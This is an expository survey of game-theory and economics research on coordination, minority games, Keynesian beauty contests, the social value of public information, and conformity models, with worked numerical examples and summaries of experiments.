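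Kets reviews these experiments along with others on the minority game and on choosing between roads. Without communicating, people quickly come close to the equilibrium number, a degree of coordination that researchers have called "magical". But individuals do not play equilibrium strategies. In a market-entry experiment by Ido Erev and Amnon Rapoport, people differed a great deal from one another and kept changing their own choices, even with experience. When Reinhard Selten and colleagues had people choose between roads, the average number on each road was very close to the equilibrium, but large fluctuations lasted until the end. The researchers could also reject the explanation that people were choosing at random.

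Selten and colleagues found that some drivers switched roads after being stuck in traffic, while others stayed because they expected the rest to switch. Each habit makes sense only if some people have the other one. The minority-game model predicts this mix, whereas standard models of learning predict that people will settle on fixed roles. The finding supports the model only moderately, however, because Selten and colleagues could not tell what rules 42 percent of their subjects were following. People may well be using odd rules that happen to balance one another, as in the model, but the experiments don't establish that they are.

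It is also unclear whether more information helps players. In a study by Giulio Bottazzi and Giovanna Devetag, people playing the minority game did better as a group when they could see the results of more past rounds. When they could also see what each of the others had chosen, they switched sides less often, especially after winning. But Erev and Rapoport found that showing people the others' actions could lower average earnings.

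Seeing who did what matters more in market entry than in the minority game. A player who always enters can persuade others to stay out, because they are better off out of a full market. In a minority game of 101 people, if 50 commit to each side, the last person loses whichever side she picks, so the others can't deter her from joining either. Players can instead take turns winning, each about half the time. Kets cites some evidence that small groups choosing between roads do this, but she thinks large groups are unlikely to manage it.

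### Conformists and rebels

Real groups probably contain both Keynesian players and minority-seekers. If the three judges are a mix of the two, the equilibria are easy to work out.

| Minority-seekers | Equilibria | Judges who get what they want |
|---|---|---|
| none | AAA, BBB | 3 |
| Tess | AAB, BBA | 3 |
| Sam and Tess | AAB, ABA, BAB, BBA | 2 |
| all three | the six two-to-one splits | 1 |

With one minority-seeker, everyone can get what they want. Ruth and Sam vote together and win, and Tess votes the other way and loses, as she wanted. Each additional minority-seeker leaves one more person disappointed.

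Matching pennies also has one matcher and one differer, but they cannot both be happy, because Ruth wants to match the person who wants to differ from her. The same thing happens in a *fashion game*, where people care about particular neighbours rather than a vote. If Ruth copies Sam's clothes and Sam avoids looking like Ruth, they will keep changing what they wear.

A few rebels can also change what the conformists do. In the model in *Hipsters on Networks* (2017), two products compete in a network of people, and each person adopts one only when enough of her neighbours have adopted either product. Conformists choose the product that most of their neighbours have, and hipsters choose whichever was less popular some time earlier. A small group of hipsters can lead to a majority for the less established product, because their conformist neighbours copy them and others copy those neighbours.

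*The Hipster Effect* (Touboul, 2014) shows that people who try to differ can also end up looking the same. In its model, conformists and hipsters choose between two styles, and each person changes style at random moments. A conformist is more likely to change when most people have the other style, and a hipster when most people share her style. People see only how common each style was some time ago.

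If news travels instantly and most people are hipsters, neither style takes over, because the hipsters undo any trend as it starts. If most people are conformists and their choices are not too random, they settle on one style. The hipsters then choose the other style, so they look alike too.

Delay changes the result when hipsters are in the majority. In Touboul's words, they "create the trends they will soon try to escape". Suppose that by chance slightly more people have beards than not. The hipsters eventually notice, and the bearded ones begin to shave, unaware that the others are shaving too. By the time they find out that beards have become rare, nearly everyone has shaved, and they all start growing beards again.

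How long the delay has to be depends on how strongly people react. Touboul's measure of this, λ, is the share of hipsters minus the share of conformists, multiplied by how sensitive people are to a trend and how much weight they give to others. If λ is below 1, the population answers an imbalance with a smaller one in the other direction, and the imbalance dies out however old the news is. If λ is above 1, swings begin when the delay is longer than

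(π − arctan √(λ² − 1)) / (2√(λ² − 1)),

where 1 is the average time a person keeps a style when both are equally common. This critical delay is 1.03 when λ is 1.5, 0.60 when λ is 2 and 0.24 when λ is 4. Touboul simulated 1,000 people with λ = 2. With a delay of 0.5 the styles stayed mixed, and with delays of 0.7 and 1.5 the population swung back and forth. This happened whether everyone was a hipster or only two-thirds were.

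In another version, everyone is a hipster and news takes longer to arrive from people who live further away. The hipsters moved together when they were spread over a medium distance, but not a short or long one. Over a short distance the news is fresh, and over a long one it reaches people at such different times that they don't react together. As in the El Farol bar, differences between people keep them from all doing the same thing.

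Swings can also occur without delay. If hipsters mainly oppose the conformists, while conformists follow everybody, including the hipsters, then the hipsters keep switching away and the conformists keep following them, much as in Ruth and Sam's game of matching pennies.

Touboul derives his result from mathematics and simulation and does not test it on fashion data. He describes his two types as caricatures. With only two styles, many people will look alike whatever they do, so the result is more informative about when hipsters change than about how varied they look.

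### Complements and substitutes

Guesses in the two-thirds game are strategic complements, because a player wants to raise her guess when the others raise theirs. Actions are *strategic substitutes* if she wants to lower hers when the others raise theirs. Matching the winner also involves complements, while differing from the winner, entering a market and going to the El Farol bar involve substitutes. People who face substitutes don't necessarily like being different, since someone may avoid a crowded bar only because she wants a seat.

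Games that reward matching are hard to compare fairly with games that reward differing, because they usually differ in other ways as well. In *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games*, Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2019) used two guessing games with the same equilibrium. Players choose whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the player closest to her target wins. With complements, a player's target is 20 plus two-thirds of the average of the others' guesses. With substitutes, it is 100 minus two-thirds of that average. The only equilibrium in both games is for everybody to guess 60, which makes the target 20 + 40 = 60 in the first and 100 − 40 = 60 in the second.

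If level-0 players choose 50 on average, players take an average of 2 steps of reasoning, and the group is large, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that choices will be closer to 60 with substitutes than with complements.

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
| Level 1 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Level 2 | 54.8 | 59.3 |
| Level 3 | 55.5 | 59.8 |

Level-0 players guess too low on average. With complements, everyone who responds to them also guesses too low, but with substitutes, level-1 players respond by guessing too high. If a level-2 player in the substitutes game expects a mixture of low and high guesses, the errors nearly cancel out and her best guess is close to 60. In the simple level-k model, she instead expects everyone to be exactly one step behind her, and each level's guess is as far from 60 with substitutes as with complements. The group's average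 is still closer to 60 with substitutes, because the levels' guesses fall on alternate sides of 60.

Hanaki and colleagues tested this on 1,432 students, who played in groups of 2 to 16 or in groups whose size they didn't know. Each student played both games for a prize of 8 euros. Half started with one game and half with the other, and they learned no results between games. The table gives the average distance from 60 in the first game each student played.

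| Group size | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 24.7 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 18.4 |
| 8 | 23.4 | 9.2 |
| unknown | 21.0 | 15.5 |

In groups of five or more, guesses were significantly further from equilibrium with complements than with substitutes, but in groups of two to four the difference was not significant. Comparing each student's own two guesses gave the same result. The gap was between 7 and 12 points in the larger groups and those of unknown size, and 2 points or less in the smaller ones.

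The theory predicts this for pairs, because the two games are then equivalent. Whoever guesses closer to 60 wins in both. If Ruth guesses 50 and Sam guesses 80, Ruth wins both games. With complements, she misses her target by 23.3 and Sam misses his by 26.7. With substitutes, she misses by 3.3 and he misses by 13.3.

The theory also predicts a difference between the games with substitutes and complements in groups of three and four, but guesses in these groups were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 100 in both games, with peaks at 50 and 60. In larger groups, guesses gathered around 60 with substitutes but stayed spread out with complements. Hanaki and colleagues suggest that people may think differently in very small groups, but they did not test this.

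The distances are also much larger than the cognitive hierarchy model predicts. A random pick from 0 to 100 would be about 26 away from 60 on average, so the students facing complements did hardly better than chance. The model correctly predicts the direction of the difference for larger groups, but most of these students were not carefully reasoning one or two steps from 50.

Hanaki and colleagues cite market experiments with similar results, in which people repeatedly forecast a price that depended on their own forecasts. When higher forecasts lowered the price, it quickly reached its equilibrium, but when they raised it, the price often swung widely, in patterns that looked like bubbles and crashes. Keynes's speculators are in the second situation, since they buy when they expect others to value a share more highly.

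Substitutes do not always have this calming effect, as El Farol and Touboul's hipsters show. In the guessing game, everyone can be right by giving the same answer, 60, but at El Farol some people have to go to the bar while others stay home. Each round of responses in the guessing game is also smaller than the last, because a player's target falls by only 6 when the others' average rises by 9. If all 100 people used the same forecast for El Farol, changing that forecast by one or two people could send them all to the bar or keep them all at home.

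## What if players want both to be right and to be close to the others?

In the guessing game with complements, a player's target was 20 plus two-thirds of the average guess. Since 20 is a third of 60, players were in effect trying to be near both 60 and one another. They could work out the 60 from the rules. Keynes's investors have a similar mix of goals, but they have no rules from which to work out what a company will earn.

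Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, put this mixture into a model that much later work uses. A large number of players each choose a number. The truth, θ, is also a number, and nobody knows it exactly. If a player chooses a and the average choice is ā, her payoff is

−(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(a − ā)²

plus a term that she cannot affect, which matters only for judging how well the players do as a group. The payoff consists of a penalty for being wrong and a penalty for being far from the others. The *coordination weight*, r, is how much she cares about being near the others compared with being right.

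Suppose Ruth knew that the truth was 30 and the average choice was 20. If r were 0.25, she would do best to choose 27.5, which is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 20. From there, a small move in either direction would cost her as much on one penalty as it saved on the other. In fact she knows neither number, so she uses what she expects them to be:

best response = (1 − r) × E[truth] + r × E[average choice]

where E means "her expectation of". Morris and Shin take r to be between 0 and 1. If r is negative, she wants to be far from the average, so the same formula covers differing as well as matching.

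### How much to trust what everyone knows

Each player in the model sees a *public signal* about the truth that everyone sees, such as a newspaper's valuation of a company, and a *private signal* that only she sees, such as the result of her own research. The *precision* of a signal is 1 divided by its average squared error. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β.

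Suppose the newspaper values a share at 20, Ruth's own research points to 30, and the two signals are equally precise. Her best estimate of the true value is halfway between them, 25. To be close to the others, she also has to predict their choices. She can't see their private signals, but the errors in these cancel out over many people, so she expects them to average 25, her estimate of the true value. The others have also read the newspaper, which pulls their choices towards 20, so she expects the average choice to be lower than 25.

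How much lower depends on the weight the others give the newspaper. Suppose everyone gives it a weight of k, and their own research 1 − k. Ruth then expects an average choice of 20k + 25(1 − k), or 25 − 5k. If r is 0.5, her best response is halfway between 25 and that average, which is 25 − 2.5k. In equilibrium she follows the same rule as everyone else, so she chooses 20k + 30(1 − k), or 30 − 10k. The two expressions are equal when k is 2/3, so Ruth chooses 23.3.

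The same steps with letters give the general result:

weight on the public signal = α / (α + β(1 − r))

| Coordination weight (r) | Weight on the newspaper | Ruth's choice | Average she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 23.3 | 21.7 |
| 0.75 | 4/5 | 22 | 21 |
| close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 20 | close to 20 |

When r is 0, Ruth cares only about the truth and gives the signals equal weight. As r rises, she relies more on the newspaper because it is a better guide to what the others will do, though its accuracy is unchanged. When r is −1, she relies more on her own research. Her best response is then twice her estimate of the truth minus the average she expects from the others, so if she expects that average to be 1.7 below her estimate, she chooses a number 1.7 above her estimate. Morris and Shin examine a slightly different game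 with strategic substitutes and find the same split between the two signals. In their words, players "accentuate their differences" to avoid acting alike.

Morris and Shin prove that this equilibrium is the only one when r is between 0 and 1, whereas Keynes's competition has over a billion equilibria. Even a slight wish to be right rules out every other equilibrium. If r is exactly 1, being right no longer matters, and the players can again settle on any number. The public signal is then a natural focal point, and players' equilibrium choices approach it as r gets close to 1.

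### Keynes's degrees

In the model, average opinion also moves closer to the newspaper's figure at each of Keynes's degrees. Suppose the truth is 30, so the private signals average 30, and the newspaper still reports 20. At the first degree, people estimate the truth, and their estimates average 25. At the second, they estimate the average of those estimates. Someone whose own estimate is 25 expects other people's private signals to average 25, and so expects their estimates to average 22.5. At the third, people estimate the average answer at the second, and their answers average 21.25.

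| Degree | Weight on the truth | Weight on the newspaper | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 25 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 21.25 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 15/16 | 20.6 |

In general, the weight on the truth at degree k is (β/(α + β))^k. At very high degrees, almost only public information matters.

In equilibrium, a player's choice is a weighted average of the player's answers at every degree. If r is 0.5, Ruth's choice of 23.3 is half of her first-degree answer, 25, plus a quarter of her second-degree answer, 22.5, plus an eighth of her third-degree answer, 21.25, and so on. A larger r shifts weight to the higher degrees. Public information can have too much influence even when each player treats it correctly, given that the others see it too.

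### Share prices when traders sell early

The players above want to be close to the average because their payoffs reward this. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows how the same reasoning affects share prices when traders want only to make money.

In their model, an asset pays out its true value on a final date, and people trade it on several dates before then. Each trader buys on one date and sells on the next. Only those who buy on the last trading date receive the payout, so they pay what they think the asset is worth. Those who buy one date earlier care about the price they will sell at, which is the next traders' average estimate of that worth. The price on each date therefore depends on the average expectation of the next date's average expectation, and so on until the payout.

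This chain would make no difference for a single investor. If Ruth expects to value a share at 22 tomorrow, she should value it at 22 today, because she has no reason to expect her own estimate to move in a particular direction. This rule doesn't hold for average opinion. Ruth can estimate that a share is worth 25 and correctly expect the average estimate to be 22.5.

The prices below are for three trading dates, with the same truth of 30 and public valuation of 20 as before. The calculation leaves out random changes in the asset's supply and assumes that traders learn nothing from past prices.

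| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the asset's worth | 25 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Price | 21.25 | 22.5 | 25 | 30 |

On the first two dates the price is below the traders' average estimate of the asset's value. It then rises slowly, although the true value stays the same. Allen and colleagues prove that both patterns still hold, on average, when traders also learn from prices. In that case the price is closer to the truth than in the table, but until the last trading date it is still further from the truth than the average estimate. The patterns fade if traders become almost indifferent to risk or if their private signals become very precise, because they then trade so heavily on what they know that prices reveal it.

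Traders' short horizons cause the problem. Allen and colleagues compare this case with one in which the same traders are present on both trading dates and consume only after the payout. When the supply of the asset is very noisy, the expected price is then the same on both dates, which in the example would be 25 and 25 instead of 22.5 and 25. Keynes's idea of making the purchase of a share permanent would have had this effect. Real markets lie between the two cases, since some people have to sell early, and fund managers may have short horizons because of how their clients judge them. Allen and colleagues also mention simulations by other economists in which the length of traders' horizons made little numerical difference, so the effect may be real but modest.

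Market data provide some indirect support. Over periods of about one to twelve months, share returns tend to continue in the same direction, much as the price in the table does. But investors who were slow to react to news would produce the same pattern. Direct tests are difficult because researchers rarely know an asset's true value and can't observe private information, as Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2021) point out in *Public information and the concern for coordination*.

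*Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) cites two related studies. Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher studied how markets responded to statements by members of the committee that sets American interest rates, and argued that imprecise public information made the committee's later decisions harder to predict. Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied lenders who shared a borrower. When information about the borrower became public, defaults rose and the borrower's debt fell permanently. We would expect this if lenders worry about what the other lenders will do, because a lender who already had the information learns only that the others now have it too. Neither study tests the account of share prices.

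### When better public information does harm

Errors in private signals cancel out in the average, but an error in a public signal, such as a newspaper report, misleads everyone who relies on it in the same way. Morris and Shin therefore asked whether the players might be better off with a less accurate public signal, or with none.

The answer depends on the term left out of the payoff above. Morris and Shin add to each player's payoff r times the average squared distance between players' choices. No player can change this term alone, so it doesn't affect what anyone does. But with it, players who end up close to the others gain exactly what the rest lose, so the payoff of the group as a whole depends only on the average squared distance from the truth.

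The table shows this distance when private signals have a precision of 1. The middle column is for players who care only about the truth, and the last column is for players with a coordination weight of 0.75.

| Precision of the public signal | Average squared error, r = 0 | Average squared error, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| no public signal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
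| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

If a public signal has a precision of 1/8 and private signals have a precision of 1, players who only want to be right give the public signal a weight of 1/9. Players with a coordination weight of 0.75 give it a weight of 1/3, and on average their choices are further from the truth than if they had never seen it. More precise private signals, however, always help in this model.

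Making the public signal slightly more precise does harm only if α/β is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r), which requires r to be above 1/2. The expression is largest when r is 3/4, where it equals 1/8, so private signals must also be more than eight times as precise as the public one. At other values of r the requirement is stricter. If r is 5/8 or 7/8, for example, private signals must be more than 10 2/3 times as precise. Svensson (2006), in a comment on *Social Value of Public Information*, thought these conditions extremely unlikely, because a central bank spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any single trader, and an earlier study had found the Federal Reserve's forecasts more accurate than private ones. He argued that the model therefore favours openness, although many people, including *The Economist*, had taken it as a warning to central banks about how much to reveal.

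He also compared having a public signal with having none. The signal helps if its precision is more than 2r − 1 times that of the private signals, and 2r − 1 is always below 1. A public signal as precise as the private ones is therefore always better than no public signal.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but noted that a public signal may have to be quite precise to be better than none. With a coordination weight of 0.95, a public signal with less than 90 percent of the private signals' precision is worse than none. For a central bank deciding whether to publish anything, this comparison matters more than Svensson's factor of eight.

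They also questioned the assumption that errors in the signals are unrelated. When a mistaken belief is widespread, traders and the central bank may share it. In their example, the bank has two sources, one of which contains an error that also affects the private signals. If the bank publishes the best combination of the two, its own average squared error falls from 1 to 0.5, but the players' is 0.39, compared with 0.35 if the bank ignores the source with the shared error. Svensson replied that the shared error in the bank's source should be smaller, for instance because the bank can average many private signals. If it is half as large, the players' error falls to 0.20 and publishing the best estimate is clearly better. So a more precise announcement can do harm even if the central bank is not implausibly ignorant, but this depends on how much of the bank's error is shared. Morris and colleagues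 add that a bank that successfully shapes market opinion and then looks to the market for guidance will see "merely its own reflection".

Both sides of this exchange assume that matching has no value to the group. Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, show why that assumption matters by comparing the weight players actually put on coordination with the weight that would be best for the group. Public information can do harm through coordination only if players care more about matching than is good for the group.

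Morris and Shin's extra term makes any coordination weight above zero too high. Without it, players are better off when they end up closer together, and their coordination weight is exactly right. In the example above, a public signal with a precision of 1/8 cuts the average penalty by a third without the extra term, but raises the average squared error by a third with it.

In some economic settings, players care too little about matching. Suppose an investment pays more when others invest too. Each investor considers how the others' investment affects her own return, but not how hers affects theirs. In Angeletos and Pavan's version, the best weight on coordination is twice the weight investors actually give it, and better public information always helps. The same holds in some models of firms setting prices, where random differences between prices are wasteful in themselves.

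The model therefore doesn't settle whether investors' attention to one another is bad for society. Angeletos and Pavan describe the extra term as a shortcut, and say it is still an open question why a stock market that works like a beauty contest would be socially harmful. Keynes thought it was harmful because share prices affect what gets built, but the payoff above doesn't include that effect.

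### How much weight people give public signals

Cornand and Heinemann tested the model on 288 people, mostly students in Strasbourg. Players in random pairs tried to be close to an unknown number, to their partner's choice, or to both. Each player saw a public signal and a private one, both within 10 of the number. For a coordination weight of 0.5, the payoff was 200 points minus the squared distances from the partner's choice and from the number. For a weight of 0.25, it was 400 points minus the squared distance from the partner's choice and three times the squared distance from the number.

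When only the truth mattered, players gave the signals equal weight, as they should. When matching mattered too, they gave the public signal more weight, though less than in equilibrium. Cornand and Heinemann found that the weights were closer to those of a level-2 player. Here a level-1 player chooses her best estimate of the truth, and a level-2 player makes the best response to level-1 players.

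| Coordination weight | Equilibrium weight on the public signal | Level-2 weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% |

The two predictions are too close at 0.25 and 0.5 for these games to separate them clearly. The pure matching game is more informative. Any common rule is an equilibrium in that game, and both players would have won the full prize every time by repeating the public signal. They still put some weight on their private signals, so their choices often differed slightly.

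Players also stated what they believed about the number and about their partner's estimate of it. They underestimated how much the public signal revealed about their partner's beliefs, but this explained only part of the gap between their choices and the equilibrium.

If people reason only two steps, the argument that public information can be harmful is weaker. Cornand and Heinemann show that in Morris and Shin's model, more precise public signals always help level-2 players. In the example with a precision of 1/8 and a coordination weight of 0.75, level-2 players give the public signal a weight of 19 percent instead of 33. Their average squared error is 0.94, slightly lower than the 1.00 they would have without the signal. But if matching is valuable to the group, more precise *private* signals can make level-2 players worse off, because they rely on those signals too much to match well.

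People may also pay too little attention to public information. Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019), in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, studied players who decide how much information to acquire before they choose. The players reacted in the direction that the theory predicts, but more weakly, partly because they neglected public announcements and partly because they reasoned only a few steps. Baeriswyl and colleagues conclude that a central bank should care as much about what people pay attention to as about what it publishes.

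### When players choose how much to care

So far r has been fixed, but Keynes's investors can choose between enterprise and speculation. In *Playing the game the others want to play*, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2016) let players choose their own coordination weight and found that matching tends to win out over being right.

Boun My and colleagues work through a version with two stages. Each player first chooses a weight between 0 and 1, then sees the signals and chooses a number. If there are very many players, each does best to choose a weight of 1 whatever the others do. Everyone then repeats the public signal, so the truth affects their numbers only through that signal.

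Ruth prefers the matching game, even though she doesn't value being close to the others for its own sake, because their choices are easier to predict than the truth. Suppose that both signals have an average squared error of 8. Ruth's best estimate of the truth then has an average squared error of 4. If the others all choose their own best estimates, half of their average choice is the public signal, which Ruth can see, so her best prediction of that average has an average squared error of only 1. If they all repeat the public signal, she can match them perfectly.

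In the experiment, 252 people, mostly students, played in groups of six. In each of 25 rounds, they chose how much of their penalty should depend on matching, from 0 to 10, and then chose a number. The table gives these choices as weights between 0 and 1. The last column shows how much weight a player should put on the public signal to get the best estimate of the truth.

| Squared error of public signal | Squared error of private signal | Weight chosen for matching | Weight on the public signal | Weight for estimating the truth |
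|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| two private signals, both 8 | | 0.35 | 0.50 (each) | 0.50 (each) |

The theory predicts a weight of 1 for matching and for the public signal in the first six rows. Players' weights were well below 1, but they usually gave matching more than half the weight. In the last row, where nothing was public, others' choices were no easier to predict than the truth, and players gave matching a weight of only 0.35. This comparison supports the idea that public information draws people towards matching, but each row had only six groups, and they varied widely. In the first row, the average weight for matching was 0.01 in one group and 0.99 in another.

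When the private signal was eight times as precise as the public one, players mostly preferred to be judged on how close they were to the truth. Boun My and colleagues suggest that the players weren't sure how the others would behave. If Ruth has a very good private signal and thinks the others will weigh the signals at random, she can expect to be closer to the truth than to the others. This explanation fits all six cases with a public signal, but the researchers added it to explain a result that the main theory had not predicted.

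The wish to match explains only part of the weight players put on public signals. Players also had to state their best estimate of the truth, where matching did not matter. When the public signal was one-eighth as precise as the private one, its weight in this estimate should have been 11 percent, but players gave it 30. When it was eight times as precise, its weight should have been 89 percent, but they gave it 69. They seem to have found it hard to treat two signals as unequally as they should, and this alone makes them rely too much on poor public information and too little on good public information.

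People can also choose coordination weights for others. In *Cooperation in a Differentiated Duopoly When Information Is Dispersed* (Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira, 2020), the owners of two competing firms can influence how much their managers care about keeping their decisions in line with the rival's.

### Information, networks and privacy

Wanting to match or differ from others also affects what people try to find out. Hellwig and Veldkamp show in *Knowing What Others Know* that players who want to act alike want to know what the others know, while players who want to act differently want different information. This helps explain why some economic models predict that investors will all study the same things and others predict that they will specialise.

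In a model by Murayama, players are linked in a network, and each cares about the choices of particular people rather than everyone's equally. Public information can help players near the centre of the network and hurt those at its edge. If the players' positions are unequal enough, it can hurt the group as a whole.

Macroeconomists use the term *dynamic beauty contest* for games in which today's outcome depends on the average expectation of later outcomes, as with share prices in Allen and colleagues' work. *Forward Guidance without Common Knowledge* treats a standard model of the whole economy as a pair of such games. If everybody has the same information and beliefs, the games reduce to the textbook equations, so any new result has to come from people's uncertainty about what others believe.

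Finally, a player might want to be right and close to the others without revealing what she knows. In *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest*, a player also loses payoff if an observer can infer her private signal from her choice. For example, a firm might ask its employees whether a new product will succeed, and the employees might worry that someone will hold their answers against them. In equilibrium, each player adds a random error to the number she would otherwise have chosen. These errors make it harder for players to match each other and make the average answer less useful to the firm. The loss is large when players care strongly about privacy and small when their signals are poor.

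## Do people value matching or standing out for its own sake?

The coordination weight in Morris and Shin's model measures how much a player cares about being near the others, but not why she cares. In a laboratory, she usually cares because the experimenter pays her to. But people also copy or avoid one another when nobody pays them, and some may simply enjoy it.

Suppose Ruth's friends are all reading the same novel. She might have four kinds of reason to read it too, and each has a counterpart for reading something else.

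| Reason | Why Ruth might read the popular novel | Why she might avoid it | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Her book club gives its members a discount on it | A newspaper pays her to review overlooked books | Ending the discount or the payment |
| Information | Her friends' choice suggests that it is good | Her friends can tell her about it, so she learns more from another book | Finding out that her friends chose at random |
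| Audience | She is afraid of looking ignorant | She wants to look original | Reading in secret |
| Taste | She likes doing what others do | She dislikes being one of a crowd | Not knowing what her friends are reading |

Psychologists have long distinguished the influence of information from the influence of an audience. Ariely and Levav (2000), in *Sequential Choice in Group Settings*, trace the distinction to Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, who in 1955 called the first informational and the second normative. A taste for matching for its own sake is harder to demonstrate, because an experimenter has to test whether people still match without a prize, information or an audience.

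### Demand that depends on other buyers

Leibenstein (1950), in *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand*, separated the demand that comes from a product's own qualities from the demand that comes from other people's behaviour. In a *bandwagon effect*, people buy more of something because others are buying it. In a *snob effect*, they buy less for the same reason. (In a *Veblen effect*, they buy more because the price is higher.)

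A simple formula captures his argument. Suppose that buyers want

Q = 100 − 2p + kE

units of a product, where p is the price, E is the number of units they expect everyone to buy, and k is the strength of the effect. It is positive for a bandwagon and negative for snobs. If buyers' expectations are correct, E equals Q, so Q = (100 − 2p) / (1 − k).

| | Sales at a price of 30 | Sales at a price of 20 | Extra sales from the price cut |
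|---|---|---|---|
| Snobs (k = −0.5) | 26.7 | 40 | 13.3 |
| No effect (k = 0) | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Bandwagon (k = 0.5) | 80 | 120 | 40 |

When a price cut brings in new buyers, a bandwagon effect means they attract others, so sales respond more to price. With snobs, the new buyers drive some of the old ones away. Snobs cannot make a price cut reduce sales, because they would have no reason to leave if sales did not rise.

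If k were 1 or more, each new buyer would attract at least one other and sales would never settle. Leibenstein thought this impossible because people have limited incomes and must eventually stop responding to what others buy. Gisser, McClure and colleagues (2009), in *Bandwagons and Market Demand*, treat this limit as a key part of his theory.

Leibenstein's model doesn't separate people's motives. He mentioned wanting to be fashionable and wanting to fit in with a particular group, and either could reflect a taste for matching, a fear of disapproval or both.

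### Two stable crowds

William Brock and Steven Durlauf, in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001), modelled people who choose between two options and care how many others choose the same one. Let c be 1 if Ruth chooses A and −1 if she chooses B. Her payoff is

hc + Jcm + her personal taste for that option

where h is an advantage of A that everybody recognises, J is the strength of the wish to match, and m is the average choice she expects, from −1 if everyone chooses B to 1 if everyone chooses A. The middle term is positive when Ruth is on the larger side and negative when she is on the smaller one.

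Personal tastes vary at random. If they follow a standard bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, and people's expectations are correct, the average choice satisfies

m = tanh(β(h + Jm))

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and β is larger when personal tastes vary less. The average appears on both sides of the equation because people's choices depend on the average they expect, and those choices produce the actual average.

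Suppose neither option has a general advantage (h = 0) and βJ = 1.5. Then m = tanh(1.5m) has three solutions, 0, 0.86 and −0.86, which correspond to 50, 93 and 7 percent of people choosing A.

| Share that people expect to choose A | Share that then chooses A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 93% | 93% |
| 100% | 95% |

The even split is unstable. If people expect 55 percent to choose A, 57 percent do. If they then expect 57 percent, 61 percent do, and the share keeps rising until it reaches 93 percent. It stops there because 7 percent of people like B enough to put up with being in the minority. If the share starts slightly below half, it falls to 7 percent in the same way. When h is 0, two stable outcomes exist only if βJ is above 1, meaning the wish to match is strong compared with the variety in personal tastes.

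A crowd can also form around the less popular option. If 55 percent of people would choose A when ignoring one another, and βJ is still 1.5, two outcomes are stable, one with 95 percent choosing A and the other with 10 percent. The second disappears only when more than about 60 percent would choose A on their own. But in the small version of Keynes's competition, everyone could settle on B even if they all preferred A, because only the prize affected their payoffs.

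J is negative when people want to differ. If βJ is −1.5 and h is 0, the only equilibrium is an even split. But if people react to last week's share instead of correctly predicting this week's, the share can end up swinging between 93 and 7 percent, much like the hipsters in Touboul's model.

J, like Leibenstein's k, could represent a desire for company, a fear of disapproval, or a practical benefit from using the same product as everyone else.

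### Matching to be well thought of

Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, explains matching without assuming that anyone wants to match. In his model, people differ in what they privately like, and observers think better of some kinds of people than of others. Observers can't see what people like, so they infer it from what people do. A person's payoff is roughly

g(x − t) + λ × esteem

where x is her choice and t is her private favourite. The function g falls as x moves away from t, and λ is how much she cares about esteem, which depends on the t that observers infer from x.

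Suppose an office is collecting for a leaving present. A third of the staff would privately like to give £40, a third £50 and a third £60, and everybody most admires those who would like to give £50. Ruth would like to give £60. Her loss is the square of the difference between her gift and £60, plus λ times the square of the difference between £50 and the amount observers think she would privately like to give.

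If λ is 0.5 and the others all give their favourite amounts, Ruth loses 0.5 × 100 = 50 by giving £60. Giving £50 would protect her reputation, but she would lose 100, so she gives £60.

If λ is 4 and everybody gives £50, observers cannot tell who likes what. Two-thirds of the givers are 10 away from the admired type, so each giver loses 4 × 66.7 = 267 in esteem. Ruth's total loss is 100 + 267 = 367. If she gave £60, observers would know her type and she would lose 400, so she gives £50 too.

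A compromise gift of £55 would be worse. If observers take any gift above £50 as a sign that she is a £60 person, her loss would be 25 + 400 = 425. People therefore stick exactly to the standard, because observers draw the same conclusion from a small departure as from a large one. Bernheim finds that many people conform to a rigid standard like this, but only when status matters enough to them. The model can produce both lasting customs and passing fads.

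Ruth gives £50 only because of what another amount would reveal. If everyone put cash in a sealed envelope, she would give £60.

In Bernheim's model, everyone agrees about whom to admire. *Identity Signaling with Social Capital* (2012) drops this assumption, and people then sometimes diverge instead of conforming. For example, teenagers who want other teenagers to recognise them may give up a style of jacket once their parents start to wear it. Their taste has not changed, but the jacket no longer identifies them as teenagers.

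### What others do and what others expect

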